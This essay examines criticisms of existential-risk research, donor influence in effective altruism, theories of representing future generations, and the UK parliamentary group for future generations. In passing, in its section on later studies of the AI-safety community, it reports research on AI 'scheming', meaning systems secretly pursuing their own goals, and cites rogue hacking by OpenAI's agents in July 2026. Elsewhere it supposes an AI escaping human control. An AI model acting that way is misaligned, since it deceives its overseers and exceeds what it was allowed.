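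Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A reader who is afraid of dying may not realise that the estimate also depends on Ord's view of a good future. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, with answers from 59 people in February 2026, also combined outcomes and found a median estimate of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. Most people would presumably hate both outcomes, but they might accept very different sacrifices to avoid each one.

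This is Cremer and Kemp's most persuasive criticism, and it would be easy to act on. Researchers could publish separate estimates for extinction, collapse and stagnation, and argue elsewhere about how bad each would be.

### A small group choosing for humanity

Cremer and Kemp think few people share the techno-utopian outlook. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association received 760 responses, 90% from men. Neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

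Cremer and Kemp argue that because people disagree about values, it is risky to let one group's values decide what happens to everyone. They do not claim that unpopular views are false. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an "elite" as a group that random selection would be unlikely to produce and that has decision-making power. Existential-risk researchers clearly meet the first condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the second. As evidence of the researchers' power, Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, that the British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and that a think tank passed the field's advice to the British government. These are examples of influence rather than decision-making power, because the officials were free to ignore the advice.

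Cremer and Kemp also argue that a more varied field would make fewer mistakes. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. Because everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a better solution, it supports bringing engineers, historians and disaster researchers into the field more than it supports a vote on the field's values.

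A commenter on Cremer's post replied that a specialist field need not mirror public values. People study what they care about, so longtermists will be common in existential-risk research, just as animal lovers will be in animal-welfare research. The commenter thought every moral outlook does better under this division of labour, and that democratic policymaking brings in many other interests before anything becomes law. Another reader answered that the arrangement fails if the specialists recommend something that would heavily burden everyone, such as worldwide surveillance. Both are right about different cases. A utilitarian who writes a paper on asteroids imposes nothing on anyone, but a government that monitors every citizen to prevent a catastrophe imposes on all of them and needs their consent.

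The commenter who defended longtermism also argued that ordinary politics is itself undemocratic, because it favours the present generation and gives no vote to future people, who may be most of those affected by a decision about extinction. On this view, policies that ignore future people exclude the majority. The commenter compared the over-representation of longtermists to the military governments that the Union set up in the American South after the Civil War to protect the rights of African Americans, since both military rule and the alternative were undemocratic in some sense.

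Cremer and Kemp have no good answer to this. They want ordinary citizens to approve risk policies because those citizens "will be the ones who will bear this risk", but people born later would bear it too. Still, the comparison with the Civil War is a better argument for giving weight to future people than for giving power to longtermists, because African Americans in the South could say what they wanted and object to what the army did in their name, and future people can't.

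### Who actually holds these views

Cremer and Kemp's critics also said that many researchers do not hold the views described. One reader had come to existential-risk research from health-care safety and public health, and in five or six years of work had never been drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism. This reader saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risks to patients and populations.

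AI-safety advocates also disagree about whether technology will probably save people. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI-safety organisations, with the investor Marc Andreessen. MIRI treats further progress towards superintelligence as a probable route to catastrophe, whereas Andreessen treats technology as the source of human flourishing. The comparison shows that "techno-utopian" is a poor description of what such groups want governments to do now. It doesn't show that MIRI rejects transhumanism, since someone could share MIRI's fear and still hope for a high-tech future eventually.

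In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that the field rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies. Ord, for instance, had favored research on making advanced AI safe over delaying its development. That complaint is now largely out of date for AI, because tens of thousands of people have signed calls for a pause or a ban, and leading safety researchers wrote or signed some of them.

The reply that preventing extinction needs no longtermism is also sound, as Shulman and Thornley showed with their cost-benefit argument. But it is closer to Cremer and Kemp's own view than to a refutation of it. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause, whether or not it prevented billions of births. They want researchers to study extinction separately so that people who reject longtermism can take part. If most warnings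 about AI already rest on the danger to living people, Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies to fewer of the field's conclusions than they suggest.

### Fear and emergency powers

A government that believes extinction is possible might accept almost any measure to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments answer a threat with emergency powers that strengthen their own authority. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the country's decision to give the president alone the power to order a nuclear launch.

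They also cite a study of natural disasters. More people died where governments had more emergency powers available, even after the researchers controlled for each disaster's size and severity. The result is suggestive, but countries with many emergency provisions may differ in other ways, such as how well they prepare for disasters.

Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is their main example from the field. He imagined a technology so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation could survive only with constant surveillance of everyone. Citizens might wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officers could send police or drones to stop a suspected attack.

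Several readers thought Cremer and Kemp had treated Bostrom unfairly. They noted that he was asking what would follow if such a technology existed, said he did not know whether the hypothesis was true, and warned that despots could misuse surveillance. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of "policy implications", and had repeated it in a popular article written partly for people with influence over policing and global governance. The readers are right about what Bostrom claimed, but he did present the idea as something policymakers should consider, as Cremer says. An author who writes for officials as well as philosophers should expect some officials to remember the tags without the conditions attached to them.

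The AI measures under discussion in 2026 are much narrower. Most would restrict the few companies that train the largest models and would not put cameras on citizens. Even so, the draft SAFE AI Act includes emergency orders, a kind of power that can outlast its original purpose.

### Donors and dissent

In her forum post, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to be sceptical. She and Kemp lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or was not dominant, and then tried to stop them publishing a criticism of it. According to Cremer, these reviewers were often senior scholars who feared losing money from effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy.

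Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified. Funders quickly replied that it was not. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to help fund further criticism. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders had not spoken for the organisation. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions.

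Nobody in the exchange described a donor punishing the authors, but public assurances after publication are weak evidence of how freely researchers spoke before it. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. A researcher at an institute with such a large donor may avoid criticising that donor even if the donor would have welcomed it, and there is no way to count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

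Some of the hostility also had ordinary academic causes. One popular comment called the paper poorly argued because it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The authors answered that they were listing open questions, and that nobody had judged the field's standard texts as strictly. A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had originally been a third author, which could explain why some early readers took the drafts as an attack.

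### The reforms they asked for

The 2024 chapter ends with four proposals:

1. Study the likelihood of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different future societies.
2. State the moral and factual assumptions behind every risk analysis.
3. Adopt methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how vulnerable societies are and how responses can backfire, as well as the hazard itself.
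4. Bring a wider range of people and ideas into the field, and put its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and the wider public.

Cremer's forum post was more radical. She wanted effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, fund critical work, protect whistle-blowers and give its members some control over grants. She also asked its leaders to publish how they make funding decisions and to stop classifying so much information as too dangerous to share.

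Critics replied that only the funders, or a government, could break up the funders. Cremer was in effect asking two wealthy people, Moskovitz and Tuna, to hand most of their money to people who disagreed with them. The proposal is therefore unlikely to be adopted, though it could still be right. Several independent donors would also achieve much of what she wanted. A researcher rejected by one donor could apply to another, and repeated rejection would then be better evidence of the work's quality.

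The call for public approval is too broad if it applies to every recommendation. Trade unions and oil companies do not need permission from a citizens' assembly to publish a policy paper, and it is hard to see why existential-risk researchers should. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for measures that would bind the public, especially drastic ones.

### Later studies of the AI-safety community

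In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI-safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas spread well beyond its forums.

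Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the advantages and drawbacks of the field's insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long in a field that changes so quickly. Many researchers therefore post their work on LessWrong, an online forum, where colleagues respond within days. But those colleagues often share friends, employers and funders with the author. Since January 2024, one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI.

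Critics quoted in Transformer compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into animals' behaviour. They accept that the danger may be real but want stricter evidence for it. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has made rogue behaviour harder to dismiss, although it does not validate every earlier experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

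Data on who works in the field are patchier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and found that 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. It recruited mostly from one conference, so these figures are only a rough guide. Among effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, but that group overlaps only partly with the AI-safety field.

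AI researchers in general, not only those who worry about extinction, are unrepresentative of the public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that they tend to be wealthier than most people and to benefit from new technology. Replacing safety researchers with other AI specialists would therefore not make the advice governments receive much more representative.

The largest recent study is openly critical of the field. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025:

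| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Papers that mention direct harm to society | 11% of safety papers, 78% of ethics papers |
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 of 2,182 |
| Safety papers that rely on automated metrics | 94% |

The growth of safety research is striking, but its contrast with ethics research is partly a product of the method, which put each paper in only one category. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety papers as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about racist chatbots would therefore usually count as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research.

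Silva and Oduro defend these definitions as the ones that institutions now use. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simpler definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. Under the simpler definition, much of what Silva and Oduro count as ethics would also be safety research.

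### From research to rules

A narrow research field does the most harm when its priorities become rules for other people. Silva and Oduro find an example in leading AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Most have thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that treats Black people worse in housing or employment. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The companies wrote the frameworks themselves, and people turned down for a job by a biased system had no say in them.

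Legislators can use the field's work without adopting its philosophy. A voter can understand the "critical harms" in California's SB 1047 without any view about technological maturity or 10<sup>54</sup> future lives. Donors still affect which harms legislators hear about first. But the groups that Silva and Oduro think the field neglects can ask a legislature to add the missing harm, a remedy they lack against a company's internal framework. Colorado's legislature did so in its 2024 law on automated discrimination.

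## Whether anyone can represent people who do not yet exist

One reply to Cremer and Kemp was that ordinary politics excludes future people, who will live with today's decisions but have no vote on them. Political theorists have argued for decades about whether anyone can represent people who do not yet exist and, if nobody can, what the living still owe them. They have mostly had climate change, public debt and pensions in mind.

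### The all-affected principle

The democratic case for representing future people usually starts from the all-affected principle. As the political scientist Robert Dahl described it in 1970, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. A decision about where to bury nuclear waste will affect people for centuries, so under this principle future people should have a say in it. They could change the law later, but the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that they might be unable to reverse its effects.

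Taken literally, the principle includes far too many people. In *Representing the Future* (2020), the philosopher Andre Santos Campos quotes Robert Goodin's remark that it could cover "virtually everyone in all possible and future worlds". Giving future people equal votes would also leave the living with almost no power. By one estimate, there will be 10,000 future people for every person now alive, so the living would have about 0.01% of the votes.

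A more modest version of the principle asks governments only to consider everyone they significantly affect. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, calls it a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about a people governing itself. A town that dams a river should consider the farmers downstream in the next country, but few people would give those farmers a vote in the town's elections. The principle is therefore a good reason to take future people into account, but a much weaker one for letting anyone act in their name.

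### Whether democracies neglect the future

Supporters of representation also argue that democracies suffer from political short-termism. Thompson, who prefers the word "presentism", gives four reasons for it:

- People naturally care more about the near future than the distant future, and a responsive government copies them.
- Democrats expect citizens to judge laws by how those laws affect them, which only living citizens can do.
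- Politicians hold office for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones want results before they leave.
- Older voters are numerous, and they win benefits that younger people and children will have to pay for.

He does not think presentism is all bad, because it makes democracies less willing to sacrifice a whole generation for some distant utopia.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia use a mathematical model to explain how elections might lead politicians to neglect the long term. Voters in the model do not know how able a politician is and cannot observe policy choices, so incumbents spend too little on policies that pay off later, in order to look more able now and improve their chances of re-election. Elections in the model still help voters choose better politicians and hold them to account.

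Evidence from real governments is less clear. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of when democracies accept losses now for larger benefits later. One, covering 125 countries, found that ruling parties produced fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. But another found that election years made no significant difference to carbon dioxide emissions in OECD countries, and members of both parties in the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental measures shortly before an election. Because there was little direct evidence, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians for *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*. According to Ogami, they found no sign that an approaching election made local politicians in Canada less willing to invest in infrastructure.

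Politicians who were unlikely to lose their seats were often more willing to impose costs for later benefits. Ogami cites pension reforms in four countries, and higher petrol taxes in countries with less electoral competition. This is awkward for democrats, since voters can hardly remove a politician with a safe seat. But governments that brought organised interest groups into policymaking also invested more in climate policy, which does not require making politicians harder to remove.

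Democracies look better when compared with autocracies. *Doing Justice to the Future* introduced the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which scores 120 countries on nine indicators, including forest degradation, carbon footprint, savings, pupil-teacher ratios and child mortality. The writer Roman Krznaric and his colleague Jamie McQuilkin later updated it. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries in the updated index are democracies, and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring are autocracies.

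The index only compares countries with each other, so a democracy can score higher than an autocracy and still do too little for future people. Some of the difference may come from wealth, because rich countries are more likely to be democracies and can afford more teachers (though the index adjusts child mortality for national income). None of the nine indicators measures protection against rare catastrophes such as pandemics.

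The index gives no support to the idea, raised in a post published by Edinburgh University Press (2024), that severe long-term problems might require "benevolent authoritarianism". The evidence better supports reforming particular democratic institutions, since MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025), in *Democratic Institutions and Future Generations*, note that the bias towards the present is stronger in some democracies than in others. Graham Smith (2023), in *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term*, writes that blaming short-sighted voters is too simple.

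### Authorisation, unknown wishes and non-identity

Even if democracies neglect future people, those people cannot choose or dismiss a representative. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy explains in the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025) that this matters because, when representation works, citizens can regard what their parliament does as something they have done through it. People who do not yet exist have done nothing that would make a campaigner's words today their own.

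Defenders of representation can reply that guardians act for infants and unconscious patients who never chose them. But a court can replace a bad guardian, and a child can grow up and complain. Thompson notes that by the time future people exist, those who spoke for them will be gone. Setälä adds that future people cannot provide even an informal check, because they cannot criticise what others say on their behalf. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that speakers will therefore find future generations a convenient way to promote their own agendas.

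Future people are also hard to represent because nobody knows what they will want. Thompson doubts that anyone can be confident they will want national parks or, in the very long run, need renewable fuels. Their interests will conflict too. People in 2100 may want to use up a mineral that people in 2200 will need, and people living at the same time will disagree, as they do now.

This uncertainty has limits. Thompson thinks it is safe to assume that nobody will want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Setälä contrasts claims about a liveable environment, which almost everyone would accept, with claims that future generations need certain cultural values or a restored empire. A speaker who keeps to basic needs is probably right but doesn't need any special authority to point them out, and one who goes further relies increasingly on personal opinion.

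The strangest objection is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous:

1. Who comes into existence depends on when, and with whom, their parents conceive them.
2. Large policies change where people live and work, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. After several generations, two different policies will have led to almost entirely different populations.
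3. Suppose a government uses up its cheap energy. People in 2200 are poorer as a result, but their lives are still worth living.
4. If the government had saved the energy, those particular people would never have been born.
5. So the policy has not made any of them worse off.

This is a problem for representation because a representative normally protects particular people from harm, and here the bad policy seems to harm nobody in particular. One reply, which González-Ricoy describes on the Blog of the APA, is to assign rights to future people as a type rather than as individuals. On this view, a government that lets its schools collapse wrongs the pupils of 2200, whoever they turn out to be.

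Utilitarians avoid the problem by comparing how good two futures would be, without asking whether any one person is worse off. Thompson objects that this takes away the reason most citizens find persuasive, their wish not to harm anyone. Total utilitarians may also have to prefer a vast population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller, happier one.

González-Ricoy is probably right that most philosophers think the non-identity problem has an answer. Few people would accept it as an excuse for leaving the world in ruins. But it does show that future people are not much like a client waiting for a lawyer. Extinction is a harder case, because there would then be no people in 2200 at all. The case against extinction has to rest on the people who would die, or on the value of future people existing.

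### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson first asks whether a theory of justice could solve the problem without a representative. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were or which generation they belonged to. But the people making this choice cannot change how much earlier generations saved, so self-interest gives them little reason to save for distant descendants. Rawls later required them to choose a rule of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Thompson likes this golden rule, but he thinks it is far from self-interest. A theory of justice also leaves open who should decide when people disagree about what is just.

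His own answer is that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, preserving later citizens' ability to make informed decisions together rather than trying to guess what they will decide. The less demanding version of this principle requires each generation to leave later ones at least as much capacity for self-government as it has. The more demanding version requires it to increase their capacity as far as it can without reducing its own.

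Trusteeship copes well with uncertainty and non-identity because some needs don't depend on who future people are or what they want. The people of 2200 may prefer referendums to parliaments, for example, but they will need working institutions to adopt either.

Thompson would have an independent commission or a citizens' assembly represent future citizens. A commission could include experts, but he thinks an assembly would have more legitimacy because its members would be more like the ordinary citizens of the future. His rough model is the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who could veto laws to protect the common people, though his trustees would have less power. They could suspend a law that threatened later citizens' control over their government, but a court would have to review the challenge. They could also recommend a constitutional convention when old rules became too hard to change.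 He rejects reserved seats in parliament because they would break the principle of equal representation and the people holding them would still have no real constituents.

Thompson admits that future citizens could not hold the trustees to account. He relies on the role itself, since people who take on a well-designed role often adopt its aims. That is a weak check when people disagree about what the role requires. Trustees might disagree, for example, about whether a constitutional limit on public debt protects later majorities or restricts their choices.

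Trusteeship also leaves out much of what future people will care about, such as the climate, which someone else would have to protect. Thompson's trustees could say they had done their job if a generation inherited honest elections but a ruined climate.

### Self-appointed representatives

Most people who speak for future generations hold no office. The political theorist Michael Saward's theory fits them because it treats representation as a claim that others accept or reject. As Byskov and Hyams (2022) outline it in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, someone claims to stand for a group, and the claim succeeds only if it convinces the people it is aimed at. Setälä applies this theory to young climate activists, who often make such claims for people not yet born.

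Saward's account explains how an unelected campaigner can become a recognised voice, but it is less useful for deciding who deserves to be one. A court or an international organisation can accept a claim to speak for the unborn, but this gives the speaker only an audience, as the World Bank did for Oxfam. Acceptance by the unborn themselves would count most, and they cannot give it.

Montanaro applies a more demanding standard, judging a speaker by whether the people a decision affects gain a political presence and can authorise the speaker and hold them to account by some means other than an election. A speaker for future people might give them a presence, but future people can do neither of the other two things. Her worry about funders is therefore even more serious here, because the funders may be the only people who can punish the speaker.

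### Choosing someone whom future people might accept

Byskov and Hyams agree that future people cannot accept or reject a representative. They propose that a representative is legitimate if future generations would probably approve of that person, given the chance. They compare this to a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient and must consider what the patient would have chosen.

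Anyone could claim to pass this test, so Byskov and Hyams add two criteria for climate policy. Representatives should have lived with the effects of climate change or similar hazards, because expert advisers can supply scientific facts but not that experience. They should also be motivated to represent future people fairly. Since people can fake good motives, Byskov and Hyams treat shared experience as indirect evidence of them. Psychologists have found that people who share an experience often feel empathy for each other, and that empathy makes people more willing to help. Byskov and Hyams therefore recommend choosing representatives from communities that climate change has already harmed.

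Flood victims might prefer immediate help funded by debt that future generations would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams answer that many policies, such as reducing inequality, would help both groups, and that empathy would restrain the victims. The first answer depends on the policy. A sea wall may protect people for a century, but borrowing to pay compensation helps only the living. The second answer is weaker, because studies of empathy between living people may not apply to empathy for the unborn. Setälä notes that future people appear in policy debates as statistics, which rarely arouse much feeling.

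The comparison with a patient is also imperfect. A daughter who consents for her father knows his religion, his fears and what he decided last time, but nobody knows such things about a person who will be born in 2090.

Byskov and Hyams discuss a related objection by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to an argument about fairness, because an arrangement that is fair to someone is fair whether or not that person would have agreed to it. They reply that their criteria work even if Dworkin is right, because the criteria could rest instead on a duty to consider future interests fairly. That may be true, but it raises the question of whether future people need a representative at all.

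### Consideration without representation

Campos thinks future people can do without a representative. In his view, representation is a relationship in which the represented have claims and the representatives have duties. Someone who claims to represent the unborn has to invent the people being represented, and can attribute anything to them. An official commissioner would have a legal mandate, but it would come from the present political system, so Campos thinks the commissioner would really represent that system. He would limit the represented to existing people who are subject to a government's laws and whose important interests those laws affect.

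Children can be represented even though they cannot vote, and many of their interests lie in the future. A girl born today has an interest in the schools, health care and political rights that will let her become a full citizen at 18. A boy born just before her eighteenth birthday will have the same kinds of interests. A government that represents its children properly every year will also be preparing for him, without anyone claiming to speak for him.

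Campos opposes giving children the vote or giving their parents extra votes, because parents of large families would gain too much power and there is evidence that young adults think more in terms of urgency and take more risks than older people. Setälä also sees no guarantee that young people care more about the future than their elders do.

This approach suits problems that arrive within a lifetime, such as unaffordable pensions and much of climate change. It is less useful for a nuclear waste store that will leak in 300 years. No child alive today will suffer from the leak, and by the time it endangers children living at the time, it may be too late to stop.

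A legislator who considers future people directly can take the leak into account. MacKenzie (2017) argues in *Ourselves in Time* that justice requires balancing present concerns against potential future interests. He would allow governments to discount distant interests somewhat because distant effects are uncertain, but he thinks it is hard to justify giving some generations a higher moral status than others. Schmidt and Barrett find that longtermism conflicts less with democracy than it first appears to.

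Officials who have only a general duty to consider future people may forget them, though. Setälä distinguishes misrepresentation, in which people get the interests of future generations wrong, from negligence, in which policymakers give those interests too little weight. Having no representative reduces the risk of misrepresentation but increases the risk of negligence. For example, a finance ministry could put a paragraph about future generations into every budget and then ignore it. One sensible compromise would be to give an official the duty to raise long-term effects and the right to a public answer, without claiming that the unborn had authorised what the official said.

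### Two campaigners for the people of 2100

Suppose two campaigners each tell a parliamentary committee that they speak for the people of 2100. The first wants a ten-year pause in developing more powerful AI, because a system that escaped human control might kill everyone. The second wants faster development, because AI could help find cures for cancer and dementia.

Some of the people who will be alive in 2100 have already been born. A child born in 2026 will turn 74 that year, and parliament can represent that child in the ordinary way. But pausing AI development would lead to different people being born than speeding it up would, so campaigners for either policy cannot point to an unborn individual whom the other policy would make worse off.

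The unborn would also lose little from a short delay to cures. If the pause moved a cure for dementia from 2045 to 2055, people born in 2060 would have it either way. Most of the harm would fall on patients who died in between. The second campaigner's best argument is therefore about people alive today, and so is much of the first campaigner's if the danger is only a few years away.

A committee that insisted on authorisation and accountability would treat both campaigners as lobbyists. It could learn from them but would not have to defer to either. Saward could help its members understand how each campaigner was trying to win acceptance, but the one who won over more people could still be wrong. Montanaro would have them look at who funds each campaigner. If an AI company pays the second campaigner, or a foundation that wants a pause pays the first, the committee should know before it decides.

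Thompson's trustees would ask which policy better protects the ability of citizens in 2100 to govern themselves. They would lean toward the pause if they believed AI might escape control or help a small group seize power, and toward faster development if they believed a pause would hand the lead to a dictatorship. They would also object to a pause that depended on permanent emergency powers. They would give the cures little weight, however many lives were saved, because health is not part of the trustees' job.

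The criteria that Byskov and Hyams wrote for climate policy give an odd result when applied to AI. A woman who has nursed her husband through dementia knows first-hand what a cure would be worth, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. A committee that relied only on experience would therefore tend to favour the campaigner who wants a cure over the one who warns about AI, even if the danger from AI were very large. But Byskov and Hyams prefer different representatives for different issues, so the committee could ask patients and carers about dementia and look elsewhere for evidence about AI.

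Campos wants the committee to consider a girl born today. She has an interest in surviving until 2100 and in having a cure if she falls ill at 60, so neither campaigner speaks for all of her interests. Her parliament has to weigh those interests against each other.

A legislator who favours consideration without representation would do the same, and would count later generations too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that faster progress would save a million lives a year, so that a ten-year pause would cost 10 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than

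$$\frac{10\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.00125,$$

or one in 800. If the legislator also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, a smaller reduction is enough. The committee would still have to estimate how dangerous AI is, how much a pause would help and how soon the cures would come, and a claim to speak for the people of 2100 is not evidence about any of these. If the estimates were too uncertain to settle the matter, it could recommend a shorter pause with a fixed date for review, when legislators would know more.

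## Campaigns for future generations at Westminster and the United Nations

In 2017 Cambridge students who were worried about existential risk set up a group in the British Parliament to represent people not yet born. In 2021 the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) proposed a declaration and a special envoy for future generations, and longtermist organisations joined a campaign that others had begun much earlier. Neither effort has yet given anyone formal power to act for future people.

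### The case for starting small

The idea for the parliamentary group came from the paper *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, which Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) first published in 2018 after circulating a draft. The three belonged to the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Luke Kemp later worked, had supported the society's creation.

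They assumed that governments neglect future generations because of presentism, and that British society cares about those generations' rights and interests. They did not try to prove the second assumption, and said only that several theories of justice might support it. Most earlier work on representing future people concerned the environment, and they wanted to extend it to catastrophic risks from new technologies, including AI.

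Jones and colleagues then compared institutions in six places. Israel and Hungary gave commissioners for future generations real powers, but neither office kept them for more than about five years. Finland's Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of parliament, has almost no power over legislation, but it has existed since 1993 and Finnish governments have tended to adopt its advice. The researchers concluded that politicians abolish bodies strong enough to protect future people and tolerate those that are too weak. They thought a small step was better than none, so they recommended starting with an all-party parliamentary group, which as few as ten interested members could set up. Later, Parliament might create a joint committee of both houses to check every government bill.

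Their conclusion depends partly on how they measured success. One of their three signs of success was a long life, and a body that never obstructs anyone is more likely to survive. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of weak powers from other influences. For example, Finland's committee had support from all parties from the start, and Singapore's planning centre worked under a party that had governed for half a century.

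### What an all-party group can do

An all-party parliamentary group is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It must register and elect officers every year, but it has no public money and cannot pass laws or summon witnesses. Parallel Parliament's *All Party Parliamentary Groups* notes that many take donations from organisations that want to advance a cause. A select committee is much more powerful. It has a clerk and can demand documents and witnesses, and the government replies to its reports.

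Members of an all-party group can still use their individual powers to question ministers, apply for debates and introduce bills, and the group's secretariat can supply them with ideas and sometimes with words. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, record that the secretariat drafted part of a speech that Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, gave in a May 2021 debate. In it she called for a law on the wellbeing of future generations. Hobhouse could change or omit the secretariat's words, as Heinrich could with the work of his Horizon fellow.

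The founders claimed more than this. In a Huffington Post article, which CSER quotes, they asked who was there "to represent the interests of 'generations not yet born'". The group's official aim was to represent future generations and safeguard their rights. But its staff described their mission as giving parliamentarians impartial education, support and advice. That role is easier to defend because it doesn't require authorisation from future generations.

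### Who ran the group and who paid

CSER hosted the secretariat, and students and volunteers ran it until March 2019. The first officers included Labour and Conservative MPs and Martin Rees, an astronomer and peer who had co-founded CSER. According to *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (Hanton, 2018), Rees named AI, biological risks and cyber risks as three technological dangers at the launch.

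Paid staff then took over, funded by donors concerned about existential risk. The group's first impact report, APPG for Future Generations, names the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded CSER.

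The secretariat cost £63,500 over the 13 months to June 2021, a small sum by Washington standards, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant who had founded Effective Altruism London, did most of the work at first. His colleague Caroline Baylon came from defence and foresight research. The previous secretariat had chosen them both.

Hilton reviewed the group's record under his forum name, weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He wrote that its topics had followed the members' interests but also matched his own interests in long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemics. When Baylon took charge in 2022, the work moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton wondered whether effective altruist donors had for a while paid for work that did not closely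 match what they wanted, and thought he could have warned them more clearly.

His account is evidence against the suspicion that the donors dictated the agenda. But it also suggests that the agenda changed with the staff, which is harder to reconcile with the claim to represent future generations, since their interests presumably stayed the same.

The members could have stopped attending or elected different officers, and the donors could have stopped paying. Voters could remove the MPs, though not the peers.

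### What the group achieved

The group grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021, including 38 from Labour and 29 Conservatives. Its most concrete success came in 2020, when Rees and 16 other members persuaded the House of Lords to set up a one-year select committee on how the country prepares for major risks, one of only three such committees the Lords created that year. In 2021 the government promised to review its methods of assessing national risks, shortly after Hilton and Baylon published a paper recommending this.

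The secretariat tried to estimate its share of the credit, which few advocacy groups do. It scored each policy change for "attribution", its share of the work done by outsiders, and "counterfactual", the chance that the change would not have happened without it. For the promised review, Brian and Hilton claimed 85% for attribution and 67% for counterfactual. In 2025 Hilton gave the group 50% of the credit for the review and the Lords committee together, because other organisations had done much of the later work. He also lowered his rating of the importance of the review and the committee from high to medium, with a question mark.

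These scores are personal judgements by people who were reporting to their own funders. Hilton publicly marked his own work down, which makes the later scores more credible. He found that the government now assesses some risks over five years instead of two and publishes more detail, but that nobody has statutory powers to oversee how it manages them. He noted that the public risk register still left out risk from AI, although the government paid for AI-safety research and discussed AI in its national security strategy.

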